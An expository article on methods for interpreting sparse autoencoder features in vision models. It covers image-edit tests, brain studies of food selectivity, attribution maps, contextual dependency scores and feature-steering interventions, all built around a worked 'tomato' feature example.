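Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used such edits to test autoencoder features. They made a new image set, synCUB, because SUB's images aren't before-and-after pictures of the same bird. An image editor changed one attribute of the bird in each photograph, with instructions to keep its identity, pose and background. After checks, 2,933 pairs remained. The autoencoders used the CLS tokens of CLIP and DINOv2.

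Klotz and colleagues first used ordinary photographs to match each attribute to either one feature or a group of up to three. They then checked whether the matched features switched on when an edit added the attribute and off when an edit removed it. In an invented example, 100 edits turn solid breasts into striped ones. The features for "striped" switch on in 60 edits and off in 5, a net change of +0.55. Those for "solid" switch on in 10 and off in 40, a net change of −0.30. The score is the first change minus the second, 0.55 − (−0.30) = 0.85, out of a possible 2.

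Untrained autoencoders scored near zero, and trained ones scored clearly higher. But features that fitted the annotations well did not always respond well to edits. With top-k autoencoders on CLIP, the fit to the bird annotations improved as dictionaries grew to 2,048 features, while the response to edits peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. Evidently, a feature can be active when an attribute appears in ordinary photographs but fail to track that attribute when nothing else in the image changes.

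Edits also switched on or off an average of 21% of the features or groups matched to attributes that were supposed to stay the same. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but it's a substantial error rate for anyone interpreting one feature's response to one edit. Some of the switching may happen because attributes share features. For example, a single feature for yellow could help to represent a yellow head, crown and throat.

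The score depends only on whether a feature is on or off, so it would show no change when the appearance feature in the first table falls from 8.0 to 2.0 as a tomato turns green. The bird edits also change how a bird looks but never replace it with something else that looks like it, so they have no equivalent of the red ball.

A companion set, synCOCO, helps test the context hypothesis with 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which an editor has removed one kind of object and kept the rest. One feature matched to "sports ball" had four tennis scenes as its top images, including one with no visible ball. If it responds to tennis scenes, it should stay active after the ball is removed. The equivalent test for the tomato feature is to remove the tomato from a salad and leave the lettuce, bowl and fork. No published study appears to have applied edits of this kind to autoencoder features for food.

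### Food and its look-alikes in the human brain

Neuroscientists have tested whether a response to food depends on what food looks like. In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) analysed brain scans of eight people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. The scans record activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain many neurons. The researchers split each person's voxel responses into about 20 components. Each component has a response to every image and a weight in every voxel. Like a sparse autoencoder, the method reconstructs measured activity as a sum of parts, but it uses far fewer parts.

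Five components were consistent across people. Four responded to scenes, faces, text and bodies, as earlier research would suggest. The fifth unexpectedly responded to food. Its top images mostly showed prepared dishes such as pizza, and also shared warm colours, curved shapes and rich textures.

Khosla and colleagues used several controls to separate food from these looks:

- **Statistical control:** The component's response had a correlation of 0.58 with how prominent food was in an image, after they removed the influence of measured colour, curvature and texture. The strongest colour measure had a correlation of only 0.16 after they removed the influence of food.
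- **Matched pairs:** They paired food and non-food photographs that produced similar activity in a late layer of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Food still produced the stronger response in every participant.
- **Reversed colours:** They compared food in cool colours with other things in warm colours. Food again produced the stronger response in every participant.
- **Look-alikes:** They picked 12 pairs of food and non-food images that look very similar. A model of the component predicted a stronger response to the food, in both colour and greyscale.

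The comparison with reversed colours applies the test of green tomatoes against red balls to the brain, and it showed that category had a larger effect than colour. The look-alike result is less direct because no one was scanned while viewing those 12 pairs. Instead, a model built on CLIP predicted the responses. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with measured responses to ordinary photographs, but they may be less accurate for unusual ones.

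*Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2023) independently found two food-selective regions. But it used the same collection of scans, so any confound in that collection's photographs could affect both studies.

Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, later scanned six more people using new images. The component again responded more to food than to other things in ordinary photographs, and its responses were very similar in greyscale. The difference was smaller for scenes such as tabletops, and it disappeared when food and other objects were cut out and placed on a white background. With only six people, a small difference could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that the response depends partly on surroundings. The earlier controls for colour and texture had not ruled out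 this confound.

Later studies also questioned the category itself. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* argues that some responses to food are responses to things people grasp, and notes that the earlier analyses hadn't reported on tools. Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025), in *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, found two food-selective areas. Clutter and, to a lesser extent, colour contributed to the selectivity of the area between the face and scene regions. The other area partly overlapped with regions for tools and other objects that people handle. Marrazzo, Pimpini and colleagues (2026), in *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, write that the basis of food selectivity "remains debated".

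Much of this carries over to artificial features. A researcher should compare green tomatoes with red balls, show tomatoes both in dishes and on plain backgrounds, and include non-tomatoes that have more in common with tomatoes than appearance, such as other fruit. Artificial features are also easier to test, because a researcher can compute a feature's activation exactly for any image instead of predicting its response to look-alikes. A voxel, by contrast, mixes the activity of many neurons. Bao and Gong (2025), in *Food-Specific Areas in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex*, note that earlier work on the human food regions had not examined individual neurons.

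A match between an autoencoder feature and a brain region doesn't show what either responds to. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, compared autoencoder features with voxels across thousands of photographs. The CLIP features most similar to voxels in the food region had food among their top images. But a feature for laid tables could also resemble a food region across ordinary photographs, especially if the region's response depends on surroundings.

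### Choosing and checking the test images

The two-by-two test measures only the visual properties that differ between its images. A green tomato is usually as round and glossy as a ripe one, so the "effect of look" in the first table is an effect of colour. A feature for roundness might average 6.0 for all four kinds of image, which would make both effects and the interaction zero even though the feature tracks appearance. Sliced tomatoes and red cubes would test shape, and dusty tomatoes and matte balls would test gloss. A line drawing removes colour, gloss and shading together, so a weaker response to it doesn't show which of them mattered.

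A feature that seems to track a category may also be responding to a small visible part that members of the category share. Ripe and green tomatoes often have a star-shaped green stalk, and balls don't. Category would therefore have a large effect on a feature for that stalk, and look would have little. A researcher could check for this by removing the stalks from some tomatoes and attaching them to some of the balls.

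Edited images need checking because edits often change too much or too little. In a blind review of a sample of bird pairs that had passed their automatic check, Klotz and colleagues rejected 10.7%. They rejected 36.1% of the object removals that passed, mostly because part of the object remained. A leftover slice of tomato could keep a category feature active and make it look like a context feature. Editing may also leave traces that affect the activation. One way to measure this is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the plate, and see how much the tomato feature's activation changes.

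Even a category feature can fail to fire on a drawing the model doesn't recognise, and such drawings may be common. The classifier on DINOv2's features was right for only 63% of sketches. A researcher can check whether the model's vector for a sketched tomato is still closer to those for photographed tomatoes than to those for balls. If it isn't, the tomato feature's failure to fire is weak evidence about whether it tracks appearance or category. A researcher can also compare the tomato feature with other features. Suppose its activation falls from 8.0 on photographs to 2.0 on sketches. If features for carrots, cups and dogs fall by a similar proportion on sketches of those things, the drop is probably due to the style of the images. Under a top-k rule, the tomato feature may also be set to zero because features for pencil lines rank above it.

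The choice of look-alikes determines how specific a category the test can establish. If a feature's activation averaged 8.0 for tomatoes, 7.0 for persimmons and 1.0 for red balls, it would pass the test against balls, but "fruit" would be a better name for it than "tomato". Persimmons, cherries and red peppers are therefore more informative look-alikes once a feature has passed the test against balls. A perfect wax tomato is no use as a look-alike, because a vision model couldn't tell it from a real one in a photograph.

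## Finding which parts of the image make a feature respond

Look-alike tests compare whole images, so they can show that a feature responds to photographs of tomatoes but not which part of each photograph causes the response. An activation map shows where the feature is active, but attention mixes information across the image, so a feature that is active on the tomato patches may be responding to something elsewhere in the photograph.

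### How the rest of the image gets into a patch

Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, give a simplified formula for the attention step. If $h_i$ is the vector of patch $i$ and $h_C$ is the CLS token, then

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + a_{iC}\,h_C + \sum_j a_{ij}\,h_j$$

The attention weights $a$ add up to 1 and set how much patch $i$ takes from the CLS token and from each patch. A real layer also transforms the vectors with learned matrices.

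Suppose the attention weights for a patch on a slice of tomato are 0.3 for the CLS token, 0.4 for patches of crust and cheese, and 0.3 for patches of tomato. Then 70% of the weight in this layer goes to vectors from outside the tomato, and later layers repeat the process. A pizza feature could therefore be active on the tomato slice.

Some patch vectors lose most of the information about their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that in large models about 2% of patch vectors become roughly ten times as long as the rest. These outlier tokens mostly sit on plain backgrounds. The researchers trained a linear classifier on one randomly chosen patch vector per image. On Food-101, the classifier identified the dish 93.5% of the time from an outlier token, 74.2% from an ordinary patch and 94.7% from the CLS token, which summarizes the whole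 image. The vector for a patch of bare tablecloth can therefore be used to identify the dish almost as well as the CLS token. The result for ordinary patches is less informative because many of them show the food itself. On photographs of car models, accuracy was only 10.8% from ordinary patches, compared with 85.2% from outlier tokens.

Ma and colleagues traced much of this effect to patches taking information from the CLS token. In the large version of DINOv2, the patches that became outliers first gave the CLS token unusually high attention weights, which peaked at 0.40 in layer 15, and their vectors then grew sharply from about layer 17. Setting these attention weights to zero throughout the model cut the average length of the outlier vectors from 523 to 124, while the other patch vectors shrank by less than 10%. Patches could still take information from one another, so their vectors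 were not purely local.

Ordinary-looking vectors can be misleading too. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) ranked the patches in ImageNet photographs by how similar their vectors were to the CLS token, the model's summary of the image. Masking the most similar half of the patches barely affected a classifier's accuracy, but masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. The vectors closest to the summary therefore tended to be at patches whose pixels the classifier hardly needed. Registers, extra vectors that can hold information about the whole image, removed the unusually long vectors but not this mismatch. The patch most similar to the CLS token lay within the box around the object in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them.

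A feature can be active everywhere in an image except on the object that triggers it. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found such "Elsewhere" features in a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2. Removing the object from the image switches them off. The activation map for a tomato feature of this kind would highlight the plate and the table but not the tomato.

### Tracing an activation back to the image

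*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, by Han, Kim and Kwak, introduces Causal Feature Explanation, a method for finding the parts of an image that produce an activation, wherever the activation appears.

1. Choose an image and the patch on which the feature is most active, and treat that activation as the number to explain.
2. Work backwards through the autoencoder's encoder and the model's layers, dividing the number among the inputs to each step according to how much they contributed.
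3. Record the share that reaches each patch of the original image.
4. Test the result by adding patches to a blank image, starting with those that have the largest shares, and measuring how quickly the activation returns.

Steps 2 and 3 produce a map called the effective receptive field. For feature $k$ and image $I$, it is

$$\text{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\; A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

where $z_k$ is the activation and $A(p \mid z_k, I)$ is the share attributed to patch $p$. There are several ways to calculate the shares. The one that worked best, AttnLRP, uses special rules for dividing the number at attention steps.

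Han and colleagues used a 24-layer CLIP model with a separate autoencoder for each layer, trained on 500 million ImageNet patches. They ran the insertion test on layers 9, 16 and 22. In all three, adding patches in order of attribution restored the feature's activation faster than adding them in order of activation. The advantage was smaller for features whose activation maps already matched their meaning. The paper plots the results as curves but doesn't report the area under each one, so it's hard to say how large the advantage was.

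Suppose the tomato feature has an activation of 4.0 in a photograph of a salad. Adding the 10% of patches with the largest attributions brings it back to 3.0, while adding the 10% where the feature was most active brings it back to only 1.0. In this case, the attribution map identifies the patches that make the feature respond better than the activation map does.

The insertion test shows what is enough to activate a feature on a blank image, but a mostly blank image is unlike the model's ordinary training data. Han and colleagues also tried removing patches from the full image. Removing the top patches chosen by any of the methods immediately brought the activation to zero, so this test couldn't tell the methods apart. A follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026), replaces "Causal" in the method's name with "Concept-Anchored". It describes insertion as a proxy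 for whether the evidence is sufficient and doesn't claim formal causal identification, a weaker position that fits the experiments better.

The method can still correct a feature's name. For one feature, the evidence was a roaring face, but Han and colleagues note that the activated region was unrelated to the mouth. The feature responded only to an open mouth with eyes and a nose, so "open mouth" would be too broad a name. Another feature, "Despair", was most active on a patch of floor, while the attribution map pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Han and colleagues report that this feature responds only when spilled pills appear with a frowning face.

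An attribution map can't show by itself that a feature responds only when pills and a frown appear together. The map would highlight both whether each raised the activation separately or the feature required the combination. Researchers can adapt the insertion test to check this by adding the pills alone, the frown alone, both and neither, then calculating the interaction as in the two-by-two test.

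Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features in each layer to see how often the most active patches were in a different place from the evidence. Before layer 9, this was rare and happened only for features of the CLS token. It peaked at about 14% in layer 22. They judged this by eye, but the results suggest that activation maps are a reasonable guide for most features and badly wrong for a substantial minority.

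### Moving the frame by one patch

The Contextual Dependency Score (CDS) measures how much a feature's activation map changes when its surroundings change slightly. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) introduced it in *Beyond Semantics* to separate features that rely on local evidence from those that rely on evidence from the wider image.

Suppose a model divides images into a grid of 14 × 14 patches. Ro and colleagues resize a photograph to 15 × 15 patches and take two 14 × 14 crops, one from the top left and one from the bottom right. The crops share 13 × 13 patches with identical pixels, but each shared patch is one row higher and one column further left in the second crop. The second crop also leaves out the photograph's top row and left column of patches and includes its bottom row and right column.

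The next step is to compare the feature's activations on the shared patches. Ro and colleagues scale each map so that its values add up to 1, then calculate the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least work needed to turn one map into the other. Moving half of the activation by six patches, for example, takes 0.5 × 6 = 3 units of work. They average the result over the five images that activate the feature most strongly:

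$$\text{CDS} = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5} \text{EMD}(M_{m,1},\, M_{m,2}), \qquad D = (p-s)\sqrt{2}$$

Here $M_{m,1}$ and $M_{m,2}$ are the scaled maps for image $m$, $p$ is the number of patches along each side of the grid, and $s$ is the shift, which is 1. Dividing by $D$, the diagonal of the shared area, makes scores comparable between models with different grids. In the 14 × 14 example, $D$ is about 18.4. If half of the tomato feature's activation moved by six patches in all five images, its score would be 3 / 18.4, or about 0.16. If a tenth of it moved by one patch, the score would be about 0.005.

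Ro and colleagues calculated scores for three CLIP models, using autoencoders trained on the final layer. In each model, most features had low scores and formed a large peak, with smaller peaks at higher scores. They set each model's cutoff between the large peak and the smaller ones, at 0.14 for the base model, 0.20 for the large model, and 0.13 for a large model that takes higher-resolution images. Features above the cutoff made up 29%, 15% and 32% of the three dictionaries, respectively.

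High-scoring features were closely tied to outlier tokens. In the base model, their average activation as a group was 83.5 on outlier tokens and 1.7 on other patches, compared with 10.4 and 31.5 for low-scoring features. Outlier tokens often jump to a different patch when the frame moves, which helps explain the high scores. Their position is also easy to change artificially. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces them to a small set of neurons and describes moving the tokens to chosen parts of an image.

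A low score is weaker evidence that a feature relies on local pixels. A feature might be active on tomato slices because of the pizza around them. Moving the frame by one patch leaves nearly all of the pizza in view, so the activation stays on the slices and the score is low. The scaling also removes differences in overall strength. If the activation fell from 5.0 to 1.0 on every active patch, the score would be zero, even though the surroundings mattered.

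### Removing local and global features

To find out what each group contributes, Ro and colleagues subtracted its part of the reconstruction from the patch vectors, then trained linear models on what remained. The table gives the results for classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling the regions of a scene (segmentation), and estimating depth. Segmentation scores measure the overlap between predicted and true regions, and lower depth errors are better.

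| CLIP model | Features removed | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 74.82% | 25.87 | 0.884 |
| Base | High-scoring | 75.54% | 26.02 | 0.862 |
| Base | Low-scoring | 64.86% | 11.65 | 0.948 |
| Large | None | 80.82% | 26.66 | 0.803 |
| Large | High-scoring | 81.28% | 26.44 | 0.799 |
| Large | Low-scoring | 78.30% | 13.89 | 0.888 |
| Large, higher resolution | None | 80.69% | 24.89 | 0.806 |
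| Large, higher resolution | High-scoring | 82.11% | 24.00 | 0.789 |
| Large, higher resolution | Low-scoring | 82.89% | 15.48 | 0.883 |

Low-scoring features matter most for segmentation, which fits the idea that they carry local detail. Removing them cut the segmentation score by 38% to 55%, while removing high-scoring features changed it by less than 4%. Part of this gap may arise because the low-scoring group had two to six times as many features. Segmentation tests on DINOv2 and two other model families showed the same broad pattern. The depth results are less informative about global evidence because Ro and colleagues left the CLS token in place for that task, and it could supply information about the whole scene.

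Classification accuracy is more direct evidence of whether features track categories. In the higher-resolution model, accuracy was 82.11% without the high-scoring features and 82.89% without the low-scoring ones. Neither group was necessary for recognising ImageNet categories, so a feature's score is a poor guide to whether it carries category information. The comparison is imperfect because the part of each vector that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct remained in both cases. The results also cover thousands of features at once, so they don't show what any single feature does.

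Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, disagree that outlier tokens mainly hold information about the whole image. They trained an autoencoder on outlier tokens from a small DINOv2 model and found features that seemed to represent texture and background. But a captioning model named each feature from the nine patches where it was most active. Outlier tokens usually sit on plain backgrounds, so this method would produce names like "background texture" even if the object made the feature respond. Comparing the features with text through CLIP gave similar labels, but this doesn't show which pixels were responsible either. Darcet and colleagues found outlier tokens only in the three largest sizes of DINOv2. Varma and colleagues used a smaller one and counted the longest 2.37% of its patch vectors as outliers, so these may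 not be outliers in the same sense.

### Both methods on the tomato feature

Attribution and the CDS are most useful for testing the context hypothesis, that the feature responds to what usually accompanies a tomato. The table uses invented numbers to describe four possible features, each with an activation of 3.2 on a photograph of a pizza with tomato slices. The middle columns give the highest activation on any patch after adding only part of the photograph to a blank image.

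| What the feature responds to | Attribution on the tomato | Activation from tomato alone | Activation from the rest alone | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, glossy surfaces | 90% | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Tomatoes | 90% | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Pizza, active on the tomato slices | 15% | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.02 |
| Pizza, active on background patches | 15% | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.25 |

An activation map would make the third-row feature look like a tomato feature, and its CDS wouldn't reveal the mistake. Attribution and insertion would, because crust and cheese activate the feature without any tomato. The fourth-row feature's high CDS is a further sign that the activated patches may not contain what makes it respond.

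A feature can track the category "tomato" even when some of its attribution falls outside the tomato. For example, a model might recognise a blurred red disc as a tomato partly because it lies on a pizza, and a category feature would then receive some attribution from the crust. Showing the model a clear tomato on a plain background distinguishes such a feature from one that tracks context.

The first two rows are identical because the redness, the gloss and the tomato occupy the same pixels. Attribution can trace an activation to those pixels but cannot show which of the three caused it. Gu and colleagues found the same difficulty with activation maps.

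Knowing whether a feature uses local or global evidence doesn't establish whether it tracks appearance or category. Ro and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "dog", which might combine evidence from the whole animal or respond mainly to a local texture such as fur. But a feature for a dog's outline needs evidence from the whole animal and still tracks appearance, while a feature that detects dogs by their noses could track the category using only a few patches.

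Features that Kim and colleagues examined show the same mixture. One feature of the CLS token, "Green Image", responds to green areas across the entire picture, so it is global but tracks a colour. Another, "Three", responded to three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. These have little in common visually, which is evidence for an abstract concept, though three images are a small sample. "Knight Armor" responded mainly to the metallic texture and structure of the armour, so it could represent armour or just that kind of metal surface. Testing it on a steel saucepan would help separate these possibilities better than testing it on another knight.

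Attribution is more informative on images that separate appearance from category. For example, if the tomato feature responds to green tomatoes but not to red balls, an attribution map can show whether the response comes mostly from the green stalk.

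## Changing the feature and observing the effect

An intervention changes a feature's activation inside the model while keeping the photograph the same, so any difference in the output is an effect of that change. Interventions can therefore test what a feature contributes to later steps in the model, which look-alikes and attribution maps can't.

### Suppressing a feature and checking the prediction

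Stevens and colleagues use a procedure that changes one feature and leaves the rest of a patch vector alone. The autoencoder rebuilds the vector $\mathbf{x}$ as $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$, with an error of $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. If a researcher changes one feature's activation from $a$ to $a'$, the reconstruction changes by $(a' - a)\mathbf{w}$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is the feature's decoder direction. Adding the error back gives

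$$\mathbf{x}' = (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) + \hat{\mathbf{x}} + (a' - a)\,\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{x} + (a' - a)\,\mathbf{w}$$

Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct stays in the vector. For example, suppressing a tomato feature with an activation of 3.2 subtracts 3.2 times its decoder direction from the vector and changes nothing else. The rest of the model then processes the edited vector.

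Stevens and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise 200 bird species from CLIP's final CLS token, and it was right 79.9% of the time. They then suppressed features from the eleventh of CLIP's twelve layers.

| Photograph | Suppressed feature | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | Blue feathers | Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue |
| Tropical kingbird | Yellow feathers | Gray kingbird, which has a grey chest |
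| Canada warbler | Black necklace | Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace |
| Purple finch | Red feathers | Field sparrow, which has similar wing bars but no red |

In each case the new species resembles the old one but lacks the marking in the feature's name, as expected if the name is right. The researchers found these individual examples with an interactive tool, so they don't show how often suppression has the expected effect.

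A changed prediction also doesn't show by itself which property the feature tracks, because the classifier's second choice is usually a similar bird whatever caused the change. Clark's nutcracker, which is in the crow family like the blue jay, could become the top prediction whether the suppressed feature tracked blue feathers, barred wings or blue jays as a species. The table gives invented classifier scores for two of these possibilities.

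| Species | Original score | After suppressing a feature for blue feathers | After suppressing a feature for blue jays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jay | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Clark's nutcracker | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Indigo bunting | 6.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The prediction is Clark's nutcracker in both cases. The score for the indigo bunting, another blue bird, distinguishes them because it falls only if the feature carries blueness. Comparing the scores of all 200 species before and after the change is therefore more informative than looking only at the top prediction. One could also suppress the same feature in photographs of other blue birds and see whether their scores fall too.

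Stevens and colleagues also edited DINOv2, using a classifier that labels each patch of a scene. When they suppressed a "sand" feature on every patch, the classifier relabelled the sandy patches as "earth, ground" or "water" and barely changed the labels elsewhere. This is good evidence that the feature matters mainly for sand, but a feature for a pale, grainy texture could have the same effect, because the classifier may rely on that texture to recognise sand. Suppressing a "car" feature in another scene also removed a van, so the feature is evidently broader than cars. It could represent vehicles as a category or the windows and metal panels that cars and vans share.

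A feature may track a property even if suppressing it changes nothing, because the classifier may not use that property or other features may carry the same information. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that suppressing any one of three features in a language model left its answers to unrelated tasks intact, while suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the answers to placeholder text. A vision model might likewise have several features for red, so that suppressing one has no visible effect on how it classifies a tomato.

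### Turning the edited vectors into a picture

A classifier can only choose among its labels, so an edit's effect on its output is hard to interpret. Gu and colleagues make the effect visible with Reconstructive SAE Intervention (RecSAEI).

1. Run a photograph through the model as far as the last layer's input, and record the feature's activation on every patch.
2. Select the patches where the feature is most active, taking just enough to cover 80% of its total activation, and at least four.
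3. Multiply the feature's activation on those patches by a number $\gamma$, and add only the resulting change to the original vectors.
4. Run the last layer, then pass the patch vectors to a decoder, a separate network that turns this model's patch vectors back into images.
5. Compare the pictures for low and high values of $\gamma$.

For patch $p$ and feature $k$, the third step is

$$\mathbf{h}'_p = \mathbf{h}_p + (\gamma - 1)\, z_{p,k}\, \mathbf{w}_k$$

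where $\mathbf{h}_p$ is the patch vector, $z_{p,k}$ is the activation and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the decoder direction. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 suppresses the feature, and setting it to 1 changes nothing. For a tomato feature with an activation of 3.2, setting it to 4 adds 9.6 times the direction.

Gu and colleagues examined a feature that responded most strongly to images of birds with pale tail feathers. Those images did not show whether it was responding to the tail's colour, pose or prominence, or to birds in flight. Amplifying the feature brightened the tail towards white, which favours the colour explanation. Amplifying another feature, number 4443 in a dictionary for the model SigLIP 2, produced more green herbs in three photographs.

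The picture for the herb feature is hard to interpret because the feature's direction might encode either the category of herbs or a green, leafy texture that the decoder draws as herbs. The decoder learned from real images, where such a texture usually belongs to herbs, and it tends to complete an unusual vector in a familiar way. For example, it could draw a direction for "red, glossy and round" as a tomato in a salad and as a cherry on a cake.

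The reverse mistake is also possible. If a category feature makes the decoder draw a tomato on a vague patch, the tomato will probably be red, so the picture will look the same as one from a conjunction feature. Amplifying the feature in a photograph of a green tomato can help tell the two apart. If the skin turns red, the feature's direction carries colour. If it stays green and the stalk and outline become clearer, the feature is more likely to track category.

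The red ball is less useful with this method. A category feature that is off for the ball has an activation of zero, so multiplying it by any value of $\gamma$ leaves the picture unchanged. To see what the feature would do to a ball, a researcher would have to add a fixed amount of the feature's direction instead.

### Checking the picture against the feature

If a picture shows more of what a feature represents, running it back through the model should raise the feature's activation. Gu and colleagues tested this with activations multiplied by 0, 0.5, 2 and 4. For patch features, the activation moved in the intended direction in 64.4% of edits; random changes would do so about half the time. The activation rose steadily across the full range of strengths in 63.1% of series. Because the two figures are so close, the failures are probably concentrated in particular features or images.

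In more than a third of edits, the picture did not change the feature as intended, so it is weak evidence about that feature. Gu and colleagues attribute these failures to limitations of current autoencoders and image decoders. Researchers could reduce the problem by discarding such pictures before interpreting the rest.

Editing a CLS token feature takes an extra step because the image decoder takes only patch vectors. Gu and colleagues calculate how much the CLS feature would change if a patch vector moved slightly along the direction of a given patch feature. They multiply this sensitivity by the patch feature's activation, take the absolute value, and add up the results over the patches that matter most to the CLS feature. A patch feature therefore scores highly only if it is active in the image and influences the CLS feature. They then combine the directions of the highest-scoring patch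 features to make the edit.

These edits were more reliable, with 87.0% moving the CLS feature in the intended direction. Amplifying one CLS feature made car headlights taller and brighter in several photographs, and amplifying another made the white stripe on a duck's face more prominent.

The scores also identify which patch features contribute to a CLS feature. For one CLS feature, editing each of the top contributors separately had different effects, including changes in the object's presence, colour and shape. The largest contributor was an "elsewhere" feature, which is more active around an object than on it. A tomato feature in the CLS token could similarly draw on patch features for redness, roundness and stalks and still be a category feature, because category features also depend on visual evidence.

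An edit can also raise a feature inside the model but lower it when the edited picture is run back through the model. When Gu and colleagues pushed the patch vectors directly along the CLS feature's gradient, a strong edit raised the feature by an average of 342.5 inside the model. When they ran the resulting pictures back through the model, the feature was 18.5 lower than before the edit, because the pictures had collapsed into distorted colours. Combining 256 patch features at the same strength raised the CLS feature by 99.8 inside the model and by 33.9 when the pictures were run back through it.

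### Do the pictures help to predict activation?

Gu and colleagues tested whether the pictures improve explanations of patch features. They selected 1,000 features for each combination of dataset and vision model, and found five pairs of images for each feature. The two images in a pair had very similar overall representations, but one activated the feature strongly and the other less than 15% as much. An AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, received evidence about the feature and predicted which image activated it more. Chance accuracy was 50%.

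The table gives the percent accuracy for each kind of evidence. The text was a one-sentence description based on the top images. NABirds and CUB are collections of bird photographs, and Cars is a collection of car models.

| Dataset and model | Text | Top images | Top images and reconstructions | Top and low-activation images | All three kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
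| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Adding reconstructions to the top images raised accuracy in seven of the eight settings, by 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points. With 5,000 pairs per setting, each accuracy has a standard error of roughly 0.65 points, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. But the consistent direction suggests that the reconstructions carry some extra information.

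Low-activation images helped more than reconstructions in every setting, by 1.7 to 6.9 points. They also take much less compute, since they need no image decoder. For DINOv3 on NABirds, they raised accuracy from 66.3% to 73.0%, and reconstructions then raised it to 74.8%. A researcher who has looked only at the tomato feature's top images would probably learn more by finding photographs that don't activate the feature than by editing it.

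The exception was DINOv3 on ImageNet, where adding reconstructions to the top images lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's broader categories make it easier to tell which image activates a feature more. That could explain why there was little to gain, but not why accuracy fell. The added pictures may have been misleading, though the test doesn't isolate this cause. The DINOv3 autoencoder had a larger reconstruction error on ImageNet than on the other collections, and the researchers consider the ImageNet autoencoders less fully trained, so the edited directions may have been less clean.

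The results also provide little evidence about context features, because Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background. A guess can be correct even if the interpretation behind it is wrong, since "red" and "tomato" lead to the same guess when every tomato in the test images is red.

In a smaller test with 200 features, GPT-5.6-Terra was right 72.9% of the time when it was given all three kinds of image, and 67.1% of the time when it was given a sentence based on them. Putting the images into words loses some of the evidence, so the images may distinguish features that a short name can't.

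### Describing a feature from a blank image

Some AI models connect a vision model to a language model, so the effect of editing a feature can be read in a text description instead of a generated image. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave such models a white image, added one feature's decoder direction to every patch, and asked the language model to describe the image. Because the image is blank, the description must come from the added direction and the language model's biases.

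Steering can correct feature descriptions that came from the surroundings of the active area. One feature's top images led to the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", but steering led to a description of dense, intertwined branches with small dark berries and no bird. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features for which the two methods' scores differed most. In the model Gemma 3, 125 features described as background using steering were described as animals using their top images when a heatmap marked the active areas. That number fell to 23 when the inactive areas were hidden completely. These features were chosen because the methods disagreed, so the error is probably rarer in the full dictionary.

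Descriptions from steering alone were less accurate overall than those from top images with heatmaps. Ferrando and colleagues generated new images from each description and measured how often these images activated the feature more than random photographs did. In Gemma 3, the rate was 67.5% for steering and 79.1% for top images with heatmaps. It rose to 83.8% when the language model received the top images and the steering together.

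For the tomato feature, a description such as "melted cheese" would be useful evidence that the feature tracks pizza. The description "tomato" would be less informative, because a language model that detects something red and round on a blank background may just name a familiar object that looks like that.

### Corn kernels and strawberries

Combining two features can show whether one supplies a material and the other a shape. Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, added the decoder direction of a "corn kernels" feature to that of a "triumphal arch" feature. An image generated to match the sum showed an arch made of corn.

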